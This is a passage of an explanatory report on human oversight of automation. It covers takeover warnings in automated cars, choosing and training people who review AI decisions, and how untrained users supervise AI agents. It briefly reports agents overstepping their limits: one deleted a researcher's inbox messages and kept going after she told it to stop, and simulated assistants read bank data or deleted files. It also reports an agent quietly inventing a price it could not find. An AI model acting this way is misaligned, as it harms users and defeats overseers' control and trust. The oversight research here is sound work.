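A prediction may still help the car choose between those two responses. Tanshi and Söffker (2022), in *Determination of Takeover Time Budget Based on Analysis of Driver Behavior*, suggest that a car could check in advance whether the driver has enough time to take over and complete the manoeuvre. If not, the car could use a measure such as automatic emergency braking.

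Suppose the lane change takes 3 seconds and the car has 6 seconds' warning. If the driver is predicted to take over in 2 seconds, the lane change would be finished after 5 seconds, so a handover might work. If the predicted takeover time is 4.5 seconds, it would be finished after 7.5, so the car should start braking without waiting for the driver.

The predictions are too inaccurate for a margin of 1 second in the first case to be comfortable either. It is safer for the car to start slowing in both cases and let the driver take over if ready. A wrong prediction would then usually cause only unnecessary braking, though that can also be risky in traffic.

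### Testing adaptation live

The closest thing to a live test is a simulator experiment on systems for slow traffic jams. It timed each request based on whether the driver had successfully taken over the time before. Most participants could manage with 4.5 to 5 seconds. The experiment aimed to measure how much time people need, so it doesn't show whether drivers are safer when the time they are given adapts to them.

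The work from 2026 does not include that test. Kim and Jo, and Shao and colleagues, predicted takeover times but did not use the predictions to change any driver's time budget. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes a model that keeps updating its estimate of the driver after the takeover starts, but the researchers preset the warning times at 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds. In one example, the model took about 4 seconds to predict the car's position 3 seconds ahead to within 3 metres. That could help determine when the car should step in during a bad takeover, but it comes too late to set the timing of the takeover request. In June, Liang's thesis still listed trials of the adaptive budget in real traffic or a high-fidelity simulator as future work.

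### The case for a generous fixed budget

For the four predictions in the Delft table, the rule's budgets all lie between 8.35 and 9.80 seconds, so a fixed budget of 10 seconds would cover all of them. The quickest driver would lose 1.65 seconds of reading time, but the car would need no camera, questionnaire or model. Drivers could learn what to expect, and a regulator could test one number instead of a system that behaves differently for each person.

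A car can give drivers much more time to take over if the event is known in advance. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025) describes a simulator study in which drivers could sleep in a reclining seat. When they had to take over, the car raised the seat and gave them 30 seconds. A tone sounded every 5 seconds, then continuously for the last 5. If they did not take over, the car stopped. A sleeping driver needs more time than an alert one, but the system didn't have to predict how much more because it gave everyone plenty of time.

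The main objection to giving people more time is that, when they have too much, they respond late or stop taking requests seriously. Tanshi and Söffker describe an earlier experiment on leaving a motorway in which most drivers delayed their response when they had 16 to 30 seconds. However, a late response is harmful only if it leaves too little time for the manoeuvre. A driver who takes 12 of 30 seconds to respond still has 18 left for the manoeuvre.

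Staged requests, like those in *When there is no rush to take over*, can deal with much of the remaining problem. A slow driver can start preparing at the first message, while a quick one can first finish the paragraph they are reading. The handover adapts to both without the car having to predict anything.

A fixed time budget works less well when the car's sensors don't reach far enough ahead to allow a long warning. A few seconds matter then, and it may be worth predicting which drivers need them. Until a live test shows that shorter warnings are safe for the drivers who receive them, the sensible design is a fixed budget long enough for slow drivers, with adaptation allowed only to add time. The car could then give extra notice to someone who is asleep or holding a tablet, and if it failed to predict that they needed it, they would still get the standard warning.

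## Choosing, training and pairing people who review AI decisions

A hospital or benefits office, unlike a carmaker, can choose who reviews its AI's decisions, train them and decide which cases each person sees. Research on radiologists and fact-checkers suggests that employers need to test people on the cases the AI gets wrong, rather than choosing them only by seniority or overall accuracy.

### What AI help does for different radiologists

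*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 possible findings, and their error was the distance between that number and an expert standard. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. AI help reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3. After the researchers allowed for chance variation, the half who gained most improved by about 0.5 points on average, while the other half got worse by about 0.4.

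Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain from AI help. Weak readers also did not reliably benefit more than strong ones. Radiologists who read well without AI mostly still read well with it, so hiring good readers remains worthwhile. But Yu and colleagues advise directly measuring how each reader responds to the AI before deciding whether to provide it.

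An employer who does this can easily be misled by luck. Someone who has a bad week without the AI will probably do better the next week anyway, so if they start using the AI then, it will seem to have helped. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure both skill and improvement, weak readers appeared to gain much more from the AI. The pattern was no longer significant when the researchers used separate cases for each measurement.

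The size of the AI's error mattered more than the radiologist's professional background. When the AI was off by less than 20 points, its help reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their errors grew by almost 17 points. Only 371 readings involved AI errors that large, compared with 176,130 in the most accurate range, so they barely affect the overall average.

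Later work has not made seniority a better guide. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that junior doctors using AI performed worse than senior ones, but only after adjusting for the type of scan. This doesn't show which group gained more from AI. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer* found no significant improvement with AI among junior or senior radiologists. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, the least experienced radiologists gained most, but the overall rise in accuracy, from 75.4 to 78.3 per cent, could have been due to chance.

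In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) analysed a larger group of 227 radiologists. Their data overlap with Yu and colleagues', so the two studies aren't independent evidence. The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. With the predictions, they did better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, did help them. The AI was a 2019 image classifier, so its accuracy is out of date, but people may well misuse advice from better systems in the same ways.

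### Fact-checkers who overruled a confident AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran a similar experiment on fact-checking with untrained people recruited online. In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements as true or false. They saw the AI's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true, could search the web, and earned more for correct answers.

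Participants were right 73.5 per cent of the time, and always following the AI would have given 73.3 per cent. But how they compared with the AI depended heavily on its confidence. When the AI gave a statement a 50 per cent chance of being true, participants were right 62 per cent of the time. When it gave a probability above 69 per cent or below 33 per cent, they did worse than if they had accepted its answer.

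Participants also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure. They still overruled the AI too often, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29 per cent were true.

This is compatible with the laboratory evidence on complacency, in which people checked automation too little, because a person can overrule good advice on one case and accept bad advice on the next. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight in general, but its largest errors still misled them badly. An employer therefore needs to measure both kinds of mistake.

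### Testing people on the AI's errors

Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *h* of its errors and wrongly changes a share *w* of its correct outputs. The share of final decisions that are right is

a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × h

The figures below are illustrative, for 1,000 cases of which the AI gets 950 right.

| | Reviewer who questions the AI | Reviewer who mostly agrees |
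|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected, out of 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed, out of 950 | 38 | 5 |
| Final decisions right | 952 | 955 |
| AI errors left in place | 10 | 40 |

The reviewer who mostly agrees with the AI has higher overall accuracy but leaves four times as many AI errors in place. If a missed AI error does ten times as much harm as a wrong change, the reviewer who questions the AI is a much better choice. If both mistakes do equal harm, neither reviewer improves much on the AI's own 950 correct outputs. By the same formula, a reviewer who corrects 80 per cent of this AI's errors improves overall accuracy only if they wrongly change fewer than 4.2 per cent of its correct outputs.

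A reviewer who scores low on cases the AI got wrong may be deferring to the AI or may know too little about the subject. The employer can find out which by giving the reviewer similar cases without the AI's answer. Someone who gets 70 per cent of them right alone but only 30 per cent with the AI is deferring to it, and might do better by answering before seeing its output. Someone who gets 30 per cent right either way needs to learn more about the subject. If the employer has to use the same cases for both tests, the reviewer needs time to forget them in between. Agarwal and colleagues left at least two weeks between some of their radiologists' readings of the same patient.

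A test containing 20 AI errors is enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors from one who catches 60 per cent. If the pass mark is 16, the better reviewer would fail about one time in 20, and the weaker one would pass about as often. Distinguishing 90 per cent from 80 per cent with the same confidence takes about 130 errors. An AI that errs in 2 per cent of cases makes about 20 errors in 1,000 cases, so most employers will have to plant errors among the cases to get results in a reasonable time.

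The test should also include different kinds of AI error. In Yu and colleagues' data, the AI did more harm when it overestimated the chance of disease than when it underestimated it by the same amount. A test that included only diseases the AI missed could make radiologists look harder to mislead than they are.

All this assumes somebody knows the right answer. For the X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues based it on the combined judgements of five experienced chest specialists. In some jobs, the organisation has to settle what counts as an error before it can score anyone.

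### Sending each case to the right person

Once an employer knows where each reviewer is strong, it can allocate cases accordingly. Computer scientists call this *learning to defer*. The system learns from past cases when to decide by itself and when to pass a case to a person. In the simplest version, it passes a case on if the person is more likely than the AI to get it right. These are estimates from the first stage of the fact-checking experiment:

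| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone right | People shown this probability right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

Human time also has a cost. If *L* is the cost of a wrong decision and *c* the cost of a review, the expected gain from sending a case to a reviewer is

(chance the reviewer is right − chance the AI is right) × L − c

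With several reviewers, the system calculates this for each and chooses the reviewer with the highest figure, or leaves the case to the AI if no figure is positive. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) cites work by Alves and others on a harder version of this problem, in which each expert can take only a limited number of cases.

With limits like these, it can be better to save the best reviewer for the cases where their advantage is largest. Suppose two reviewers can take one case each. On a routine claim, the stronger reviewer is right 95 per cent of the time and the weaker one 90 per cent. On a complicated claim, the figures are 85 and 55 per cent. Giving the stronger reviewer the complicated claim produces 1.75 correct decisions on average, while the reverse produces 1.5. Routing helps most when reviewers' strengths differ between kinds of case, as they might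 if one knows housing claims and another disability claims.

Employers need realistic data to make these estimates, because people work differently when the arrangement changes. For statements the AI rated as probably false, people who did not see its estimate were right 61 per cent of the time, while those told that such statements had a 24 per cent chance of being true were right 73 per cent of the time. A routing system trained on people working without the AI would therefore have underestimated how well they could do with it.

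Elaborate routing may also bring little benefit. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that giving stronger and weaker fact-checkers separate cut-offs for when the AI should decide alone would raise accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Their calculation did not cover dividing cases between the two groups, which could help more where skills differ widely. Still, an employer would be wise to start with a few simple categories of case before building a model of every reviewer.

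### Having two people read every case

Suppose a batch of cases contains 20 AI errors. One of two reviewers catches 90 per cent of errors and the other catches 60 per cent. The organisation can divide the batch between them, give it all to the stronger reviewer, or have both read every case.

| Arrangement | Readings per case | Errors caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviews half | 1 | 9 + 6 = 15 |
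| Stronger reviewer does everything | 1 | 18 |
| Both review everything, and the stronger one's misses all escape the weaker one too | 2 | 18 |
| Both review everything, and their misses are unrelated | 2 | 19.2 |

If the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss the same error is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 per cent, which gives the figure of 19.2. Double reading catches three or four more errors than splitting the cases, but most of that gain comes from having the stronger reviewer see every case. The second reading catches at most 1.2 more errors in this example, and none if the weaker reviewer misses everything the stronger one misses.

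Double reading is therefore most attractive when the employer doesn't know who is stronger, or when the stronger reviewer is sometimes tired or distracted. It also helps when the reviewers look for different things. If the weaker reviewer were good at exactly the cases the stronger one missed, the pair could catch all 20.

If two reviewers see the same wrong answer from the AI, it is likely to lead them both to the same mistake. At least one of them should therefore judge the case before seeing the AI's output, and neither should see the other's decision before making their own. Otherwise the second review may add little to the first.

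The organisation also has to decide what happens when the reviewers disagree. In the table, an error counts as caught if either person flags it. If the organisation acts only when both reviewers flag an output, the pair catches between 10.8 and 12 errors, fewer than if they had split the cases. But acting on either flag produces more false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 5 per cent of 980 correct outputs by mistake, the pair flags about 96 of them, compared with 49 for one reviewer. A third person could settle the disagreements, but that takes even more time.

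Some errors can't be found by reading cases one at a time, however many people read them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system whose developer expects every group's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. If the system picks four of ten men and three of ten women for interview, the women's rate is only 75 per cent of the men's. Each decision may look reasonable, so a reviewer who sees one application at a time may not notice the disparity. Gaube and colleagues recommend separate layers of oversight, in which some people correct individual outputs and others look for patterns across many cases. A second reviewer would often be more useful looking for these patterns than repeating the first reviewer's work.

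### Letting the AI decide alone

In the second stage of the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested several ways of dividing the work on 2,000 new participants. They calculated the figure for the AI alone, because it needed no participants.

| Arrangement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
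| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases worked better than having people review every case, and it saved them more than half their time. Showing people the AI's estimate on the remaining cases made no significant difference. The radiology experiment led to a similar conclusion, that either the radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone. Radiologists and the AI would decide many more cases together if radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own judgement.

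This is strong evidence against assuming that a person plus an AI must be better than either alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows mathematically that a fixed rule for combining two probability forecasts will sometimes do worse than the less accurate forecaster, unless it almost always follows the same forecaster. Combining them can still work when the organisation knows more about the situation, for example that one forecaster reliably spots the obvious cases.

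But the rule for leaving cases to the AI is based only on whether it is better than the available people. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI decided alone whenever its estimate was above 69 or below 33 per cent. Close to those limits, nearly a third of its decisions would be wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for sorting online statements, but not for stopping someone's benefits. If neither the AI nor the reviewer is good enough, the organisation needs more information or a better reviewer.

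The rule also depends on the AI's probabilities being calibrated, so that statements it rates at 80 per cent are true 80 per cent of the time. The researchers adjusted the AI's estimates using a large set of statements with known answers. A benefits office may have no such set, and the estimates can become less accurate as the claims it receives change. Someone should therefore regularly check a random sample of the cases the AI decides alone.

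A better AI also changes the division of work. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculations in 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement still sent people a substantial share of cases, though far fewer than before. But that arrangement was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. An organisation that changes its AI model should repeat the measurements before keeping its old cut-offs or claims about what human review adds.

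### Training for different mistakes

Training should depend on what reviewers get wrong. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to the AI and to their own judgement, on a scale where 1 is the right weight if the two are independent. The radiologists gave the AI 0.26 and themselves 0.87, while the fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and themselves 1.6. So the radiologists mostly needed to learn when to trust the AI, and the fact-checkers needed to learn how often they were wrong.

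Neither lesson is easy to teach. The radiologists had already received training on the AI and seen examples of its predictions. The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement, but their accuracy hardly improved over 30 or 40 statements, so showing people the right answers for an afternoon is probably not enough.

The radiologists also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although both judgments were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, sees a shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 70 per cent. The AI detects the same shadow and also estimates 70 per cent. Treating these as separate evidence raises the estimate to 84 per cent, although there is no new evidence. Trainers can teach this with examples in which the AI's agreement adds nothing.

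Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, interviewed Moehring about both experiments. Moehring suggested training people to reason about probabilities and combine several pieces of information. He also suggested building AI that focuses on information the person isn't already using. Such AI could be less accurate on its own but more useful to its reviewer.

### What makes review work hard to do well

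Even a skilled reviewer may stop trying if the job seems pointless. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor reviewed at least five of its conversations a week and wrote feedback on how it behaved.

The tutors found the workload manageable but the task repetitive. They didn't know whether their feedback changed anything, and felt cut off from the students they were meant to help. They also had no shared idea of how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another.

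In the ninth week, the researchers added new features and used the tutors' feedback to change the assistant's instructions. The tutors particularly liked a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They also valued comments on their feedback but wanted them more often. They were still unsure whether their work mattered, even after seeing the assistant change.

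Faas and colleagues conclude that better screens alone can't solve this. Someone in charge has to decide what the assistant should do, and reviewers have to see what happens after they intervene. An employer could start with a short written standard, a regular meeting about disputed cases and a monthly list of what the reviewers' corrections changed.

The study was small, and the tutors used the new features for only about three weeks. It recorded how the tutors experienced the work but did not measure how many errors they caught. The filter could make the work more interesting but less effective, because the tutors might all skip dull conversations and miss the errors in them. Employers could let reviewers choose some of their cases but assign the rest at random.

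Reviewers with too many cases also have to choose which to check. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran co-design workshops, where future users help to design a system. They gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. Some also liked to pick answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find errors.

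Participants wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a chance to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other reviewers. An employer can meet some of these needs by telling reviewers where the AI usually fails and by setting quotas low enough that they have time to read what they approve.

### Shifts, rotation and keeping skills up

Neither the tutoring study nor the workshops tested how long a review shift should last. Results from vigilance tests may not carry over to reading varied cases, so an employer should compare the share of AI errors reviewers catch early and late in a shift. If that share drops after 40 minutes, reviewers should change tasks before then.

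Routing can make shifts harder. If the AI handles every easy case, reviewers get only difficult ones, and a daily quota that suited the old mix may become impossible to meet. The employer should therefore set a new quota after introducing routing.

Reviewing also gives people less practice at the work they are judging. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and may lose the ability to notice what is missing. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how quickly this happens, but the risk is plausible. It recommends regular practice without the AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

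Having reviewers regularly decide some cases themselves can give them practice and a rest from reviewing. For example, a caseworker could spend the morning reviewing AI decisions and part of the afternoon deciding new claims without seeing the AI's answer. Taking the task back from time to time may also improve monitoring, as in the flight simulations. The unaided claims would also show whether the caseworker's judgement was getting worse.

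Learning from the AI is a less reliable way to keep up skills. Some tutors said reviewing the AI's conversations taught them things they could use with students, which made the job more rewarding. But Faas and colleagues warn that people who learn their standards from a system become less able to judge it independently. New reviewers should therefore learn the job from people and from cases with known answers before they spend much time with the AI's output.

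### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop high-risk AI systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support".

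These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses that the Act lists, in areas such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

The Act does not define how much competence is necessary, so an employer could appoint someone with a professional qualification and a half-day course without checking whether they can spot the AI's mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise the Act for requiring only providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, although deployers control the workload, the training and the choice of staff. They argue that deployers should share this duty, and suggest testing people for bias before selecting them. They also warn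 that providers may try to meet the duty by simply adding a notice to the instructions.

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will respond by encouraging people to overrule the AI too often. This is a serious concern because fact-checkers in the MIT experiments already overruled the AI too often when it was confident, and a warning to distrust it could make such reviewers perform worse.

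Enforcement will also be difficult. One wrong decision doesn't prove that a reviewer was biased, and for questions such as fairness, people may disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material and use time stamps to check whether reviewers had long enough to think. An employer that records how many AI errors each reviewer catches, and how many correct outputs they change, would have much better evidence of competence than a training certificate.

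## Designing supervision of AI agents for untrained users

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can send emails, edit files and buy things as well as write text. Anyone can set one to work, and the product relies on that person to approve or stop the agent's actions. Nobody chose or trained this person, so Gaube and colleagues wouldn't count them as an overseer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) points out that OpenAI nevertheless told users of ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025 that "you're always in control". Experiments since 2025 give good reason to doubt that claim.

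### Four ways to supervise an agent

An AI agent can ask for approval before each action, ask once for approval of a plan, work without asking while the user has a stop button, or have the user review the work afterwards. Each arrangement is hard for a different kind of person.

| Arrangement | Speed needed | Attention needed | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Little, if the agent waits | Fresh attention for every request | What this step will do |
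| Approve a plan | Little | One careful reading | Whether the approach is right and what it leaves out |
| Automatic approval with a stop button | A lot | Continuous watching | What the start of a failure looks like |
| Review afterwards | Little, unless harm is spreading | A long, careful reading | What a correct result and a sound method look like |

Developers who use coding agents also set limits before the work starts, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), only 30.8 per cent of the software practitioners surveyed reviewed changes step by step, and people tended to oversee the agent less closely as they grew more confident in it.

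Users may not know how their agent is supervised. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and often had to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer that they could barely see or control. Under a Claude setting labelled "Needs approval", the software sometimes approved an action by itself, such as creating an email draft. In ChatGPT's agent mode, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser.

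### How often people catch a bad action

People approve almost every request they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if only 1 per cent of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent.

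To measure carelessness directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and seeded one error in each session by replacing a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer, which checks actions in place of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

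The testers would have added little as a second check. The automated reviewer missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers knew the projects weren't their own. People protecting their own files would probably do better. But the testers did badly even when fresh, so fatigue explains only part of the result.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people closer to the ordinary user. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

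The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when the user was asked | Overreach blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
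| AI model reviews first | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The AI model passed all seven overreach actions to the user, and people approved nearly half of them. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 therefore did not improve people's decisions. The rules did worst because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then usually said yes. People in all three groups felt highly in control.

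Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes. In the first group, 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68 per cent of the overreach. But more than a third of the assistant's actions were overreach, which is probably far more than in real use and should have made people suspicious.

The first group also refused about 6 per cent of the necessary actions. If we treat a refusal as reporting a signal, these pooled rates give a sensitivity of about 1.8 and a response bias of about 0.7. People could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well but were reluctant to refuse. A safer default might therefore help them more than a longer explanation.

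### Reviewing plans and finished work

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic. A plan is easier to judge because it arrives once and describes the work as a whole. But a user may reject a plan because they want something different, so the higher rate isn't evidence that people catch dangerous plans.

*Waypoint* (2026) cites a coding system in which engineers approved 82 per cent of plans, and warns that approval doesn't show how carefully anyone read them. It also describes people who put less effort into reviewing code because they assumed the agent had followed the plan. An approved plan still needs to be checked against what the agent did.

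Reviewing finished work is difficult even for people who know agents well. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to complete several tasks with an agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent had estimated a child's price because it couldn't find the real one. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

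The researchers then compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. People recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable.

In a third experiment, a new display based on that list helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident in the agent with the new display than with the older one. Each experiment had only 12 participants, so the ranking of the displays is uncertain. Still, a designer who measured only speed and confidence would have concluded that the new display was a clear success.

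### Experience with the agent and knowledge of the task

Experienced users give AI agents more autonomy than new users do, but also interrupt them more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. New users interrupted 5 per cent of turns and experienced users about 9 per cent, where a turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user interrupts it.

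Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Interruption rates can't show whether Anthropic is right, because they don't measure how many errors there were to catch. Many interruptions also aren't corrections. About 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply such context or corrections in only about three turns in 100.

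People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it, so the figures may partly reflect who stays rather than what users learn.

Agents can also stop to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. This helps people who don't know when to step in, but only if the agent recognises that it is unsure, so an agent that makes up a child's ticket price may not ask.

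Being familiar with an agent is different from understanding the task it is given. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rates how well each user understood the task. Novices achieved success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code having been written 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

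Software professionals had verified success in 30 per cent of sessions, only slightly more than the 26 per cent for people in other occupations. An accountant who knows how the books must balance can spot a script's mistake without being able to write the script, but may be unable to tell whether an agent has changed the office network correctly.

The size of the knowledge gap is uncertain because an AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent, so a session that went well for other reasons could have made the user look more expert. The gap remained when Anthropic compared work of similar type and value.

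### Four needs in a fruit fly laboratory

Passi and Singh, of the research institute Data & Society, did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They conclude that overseers need to understand what the system can and can't do, observe what it is doing, control its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. They argue that makers of agents tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons, but neglect overseers' need to understand and observe the system.

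In one task, an AI agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer passed the laboratory's check. The scientists found the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's steps, and to recognize it they had to know why one fly wasn't enough.

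Observing agents can easily become a burden. Passi and Singh describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, and few users would read that much to check an answer that named two cities.

A well-chosen picture can be more useful for supervising an agent than a full log. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging. The lead researcher plotted the left and right legs together, because in a walking fly they should alternate. If they didn't, something had gone wrong early on, and he could stop before the error spread to later results.

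But the plot couldn't reveal every mistake. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The lines in the plot still alternate and the result looks plausible.

The team also had trouble deciding how closely to direct the agent. When they gave it detailed instructions about the method, the scientists did much of the thinking themselves, but with sparse instructions the agent had to fill in the method and could get it wrong. An untrained user can give only sparse instructions, because they can't write down a method they don't know.

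The laboratory examined agents' work after each run and did not measure how often people caught errors as they happened, so the fieldwork is better evidence of what supervision requires than of how often it fails. The findings are still discouraging for untrained users, because the people involved were specialists looking for mistakes in their own field.

### Where the comparison with driving fails

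Automated cars and AI agents both work reliably for long stretches and rarely fail, which encourages the people supervising them to check less. The comparison is useful for understanding this tendency, but it misleads designers about time.

An agent can often wait for its user to decide, for example by leaving an email unsent overnight. This gives users more time than they have in a car, which keeps moving while the driver thinks. If the agent does nothing until the user answers, answering slowly causes only some inconvenience. The slowest users largely determine how much time a car must give its driver to respond, but their speed limits the design of such an agent much less.

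This advantage disappears if the agent acts first and the user has to rely on a stop button. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. An agent may not follow instructions given in a chat, so the software around it has to enforce both the confirmation and the stop. Stopping an agent can also leave a job half done, with some files moved and others not.

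Unlike a collision, many of an agent's actions can be made reversible. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of actions through its public programming interface appear irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). It used an AI model to make that estimate, and nearly half the actions were software work. A personal assistant that sends messages and spends money would probably take a higher share of irreversible actions.

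The third difference makes agents harder to supervise than cars. Nearly any licensed driver who looks up can recognise a stopped lorry, but a person may study an agent's work for an hour without seeing what is wrong. Reminders and longer waits can't do much for this person. Someone who can recognise 10 per cent of an agent's errors catches 5 per cent of them by checking half of its outputs, and only 10 per cent by checking them all. For agents, the tail that matters most is therefore the least knowledgeable users rather than the slowest.

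### Designing for the user who can't judge the work

The agent should ask few questions and save them for actions with serious consequences. If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, an agent that asks only about those would ask twice in 250 actions. In auto mode, Claude Code already lets its agent edit project files without asking, because the user can review those changes through version control, which keeps earlier versions. Questions about privacy need separate treatment, since reading someone's messages destroys nothing but can't be undone.

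Asking fewer questions prevents the decline that comes with repetition, but it isn't enough. The testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start, and people in Yan's experiment did no better with 10 prompts than with 18.

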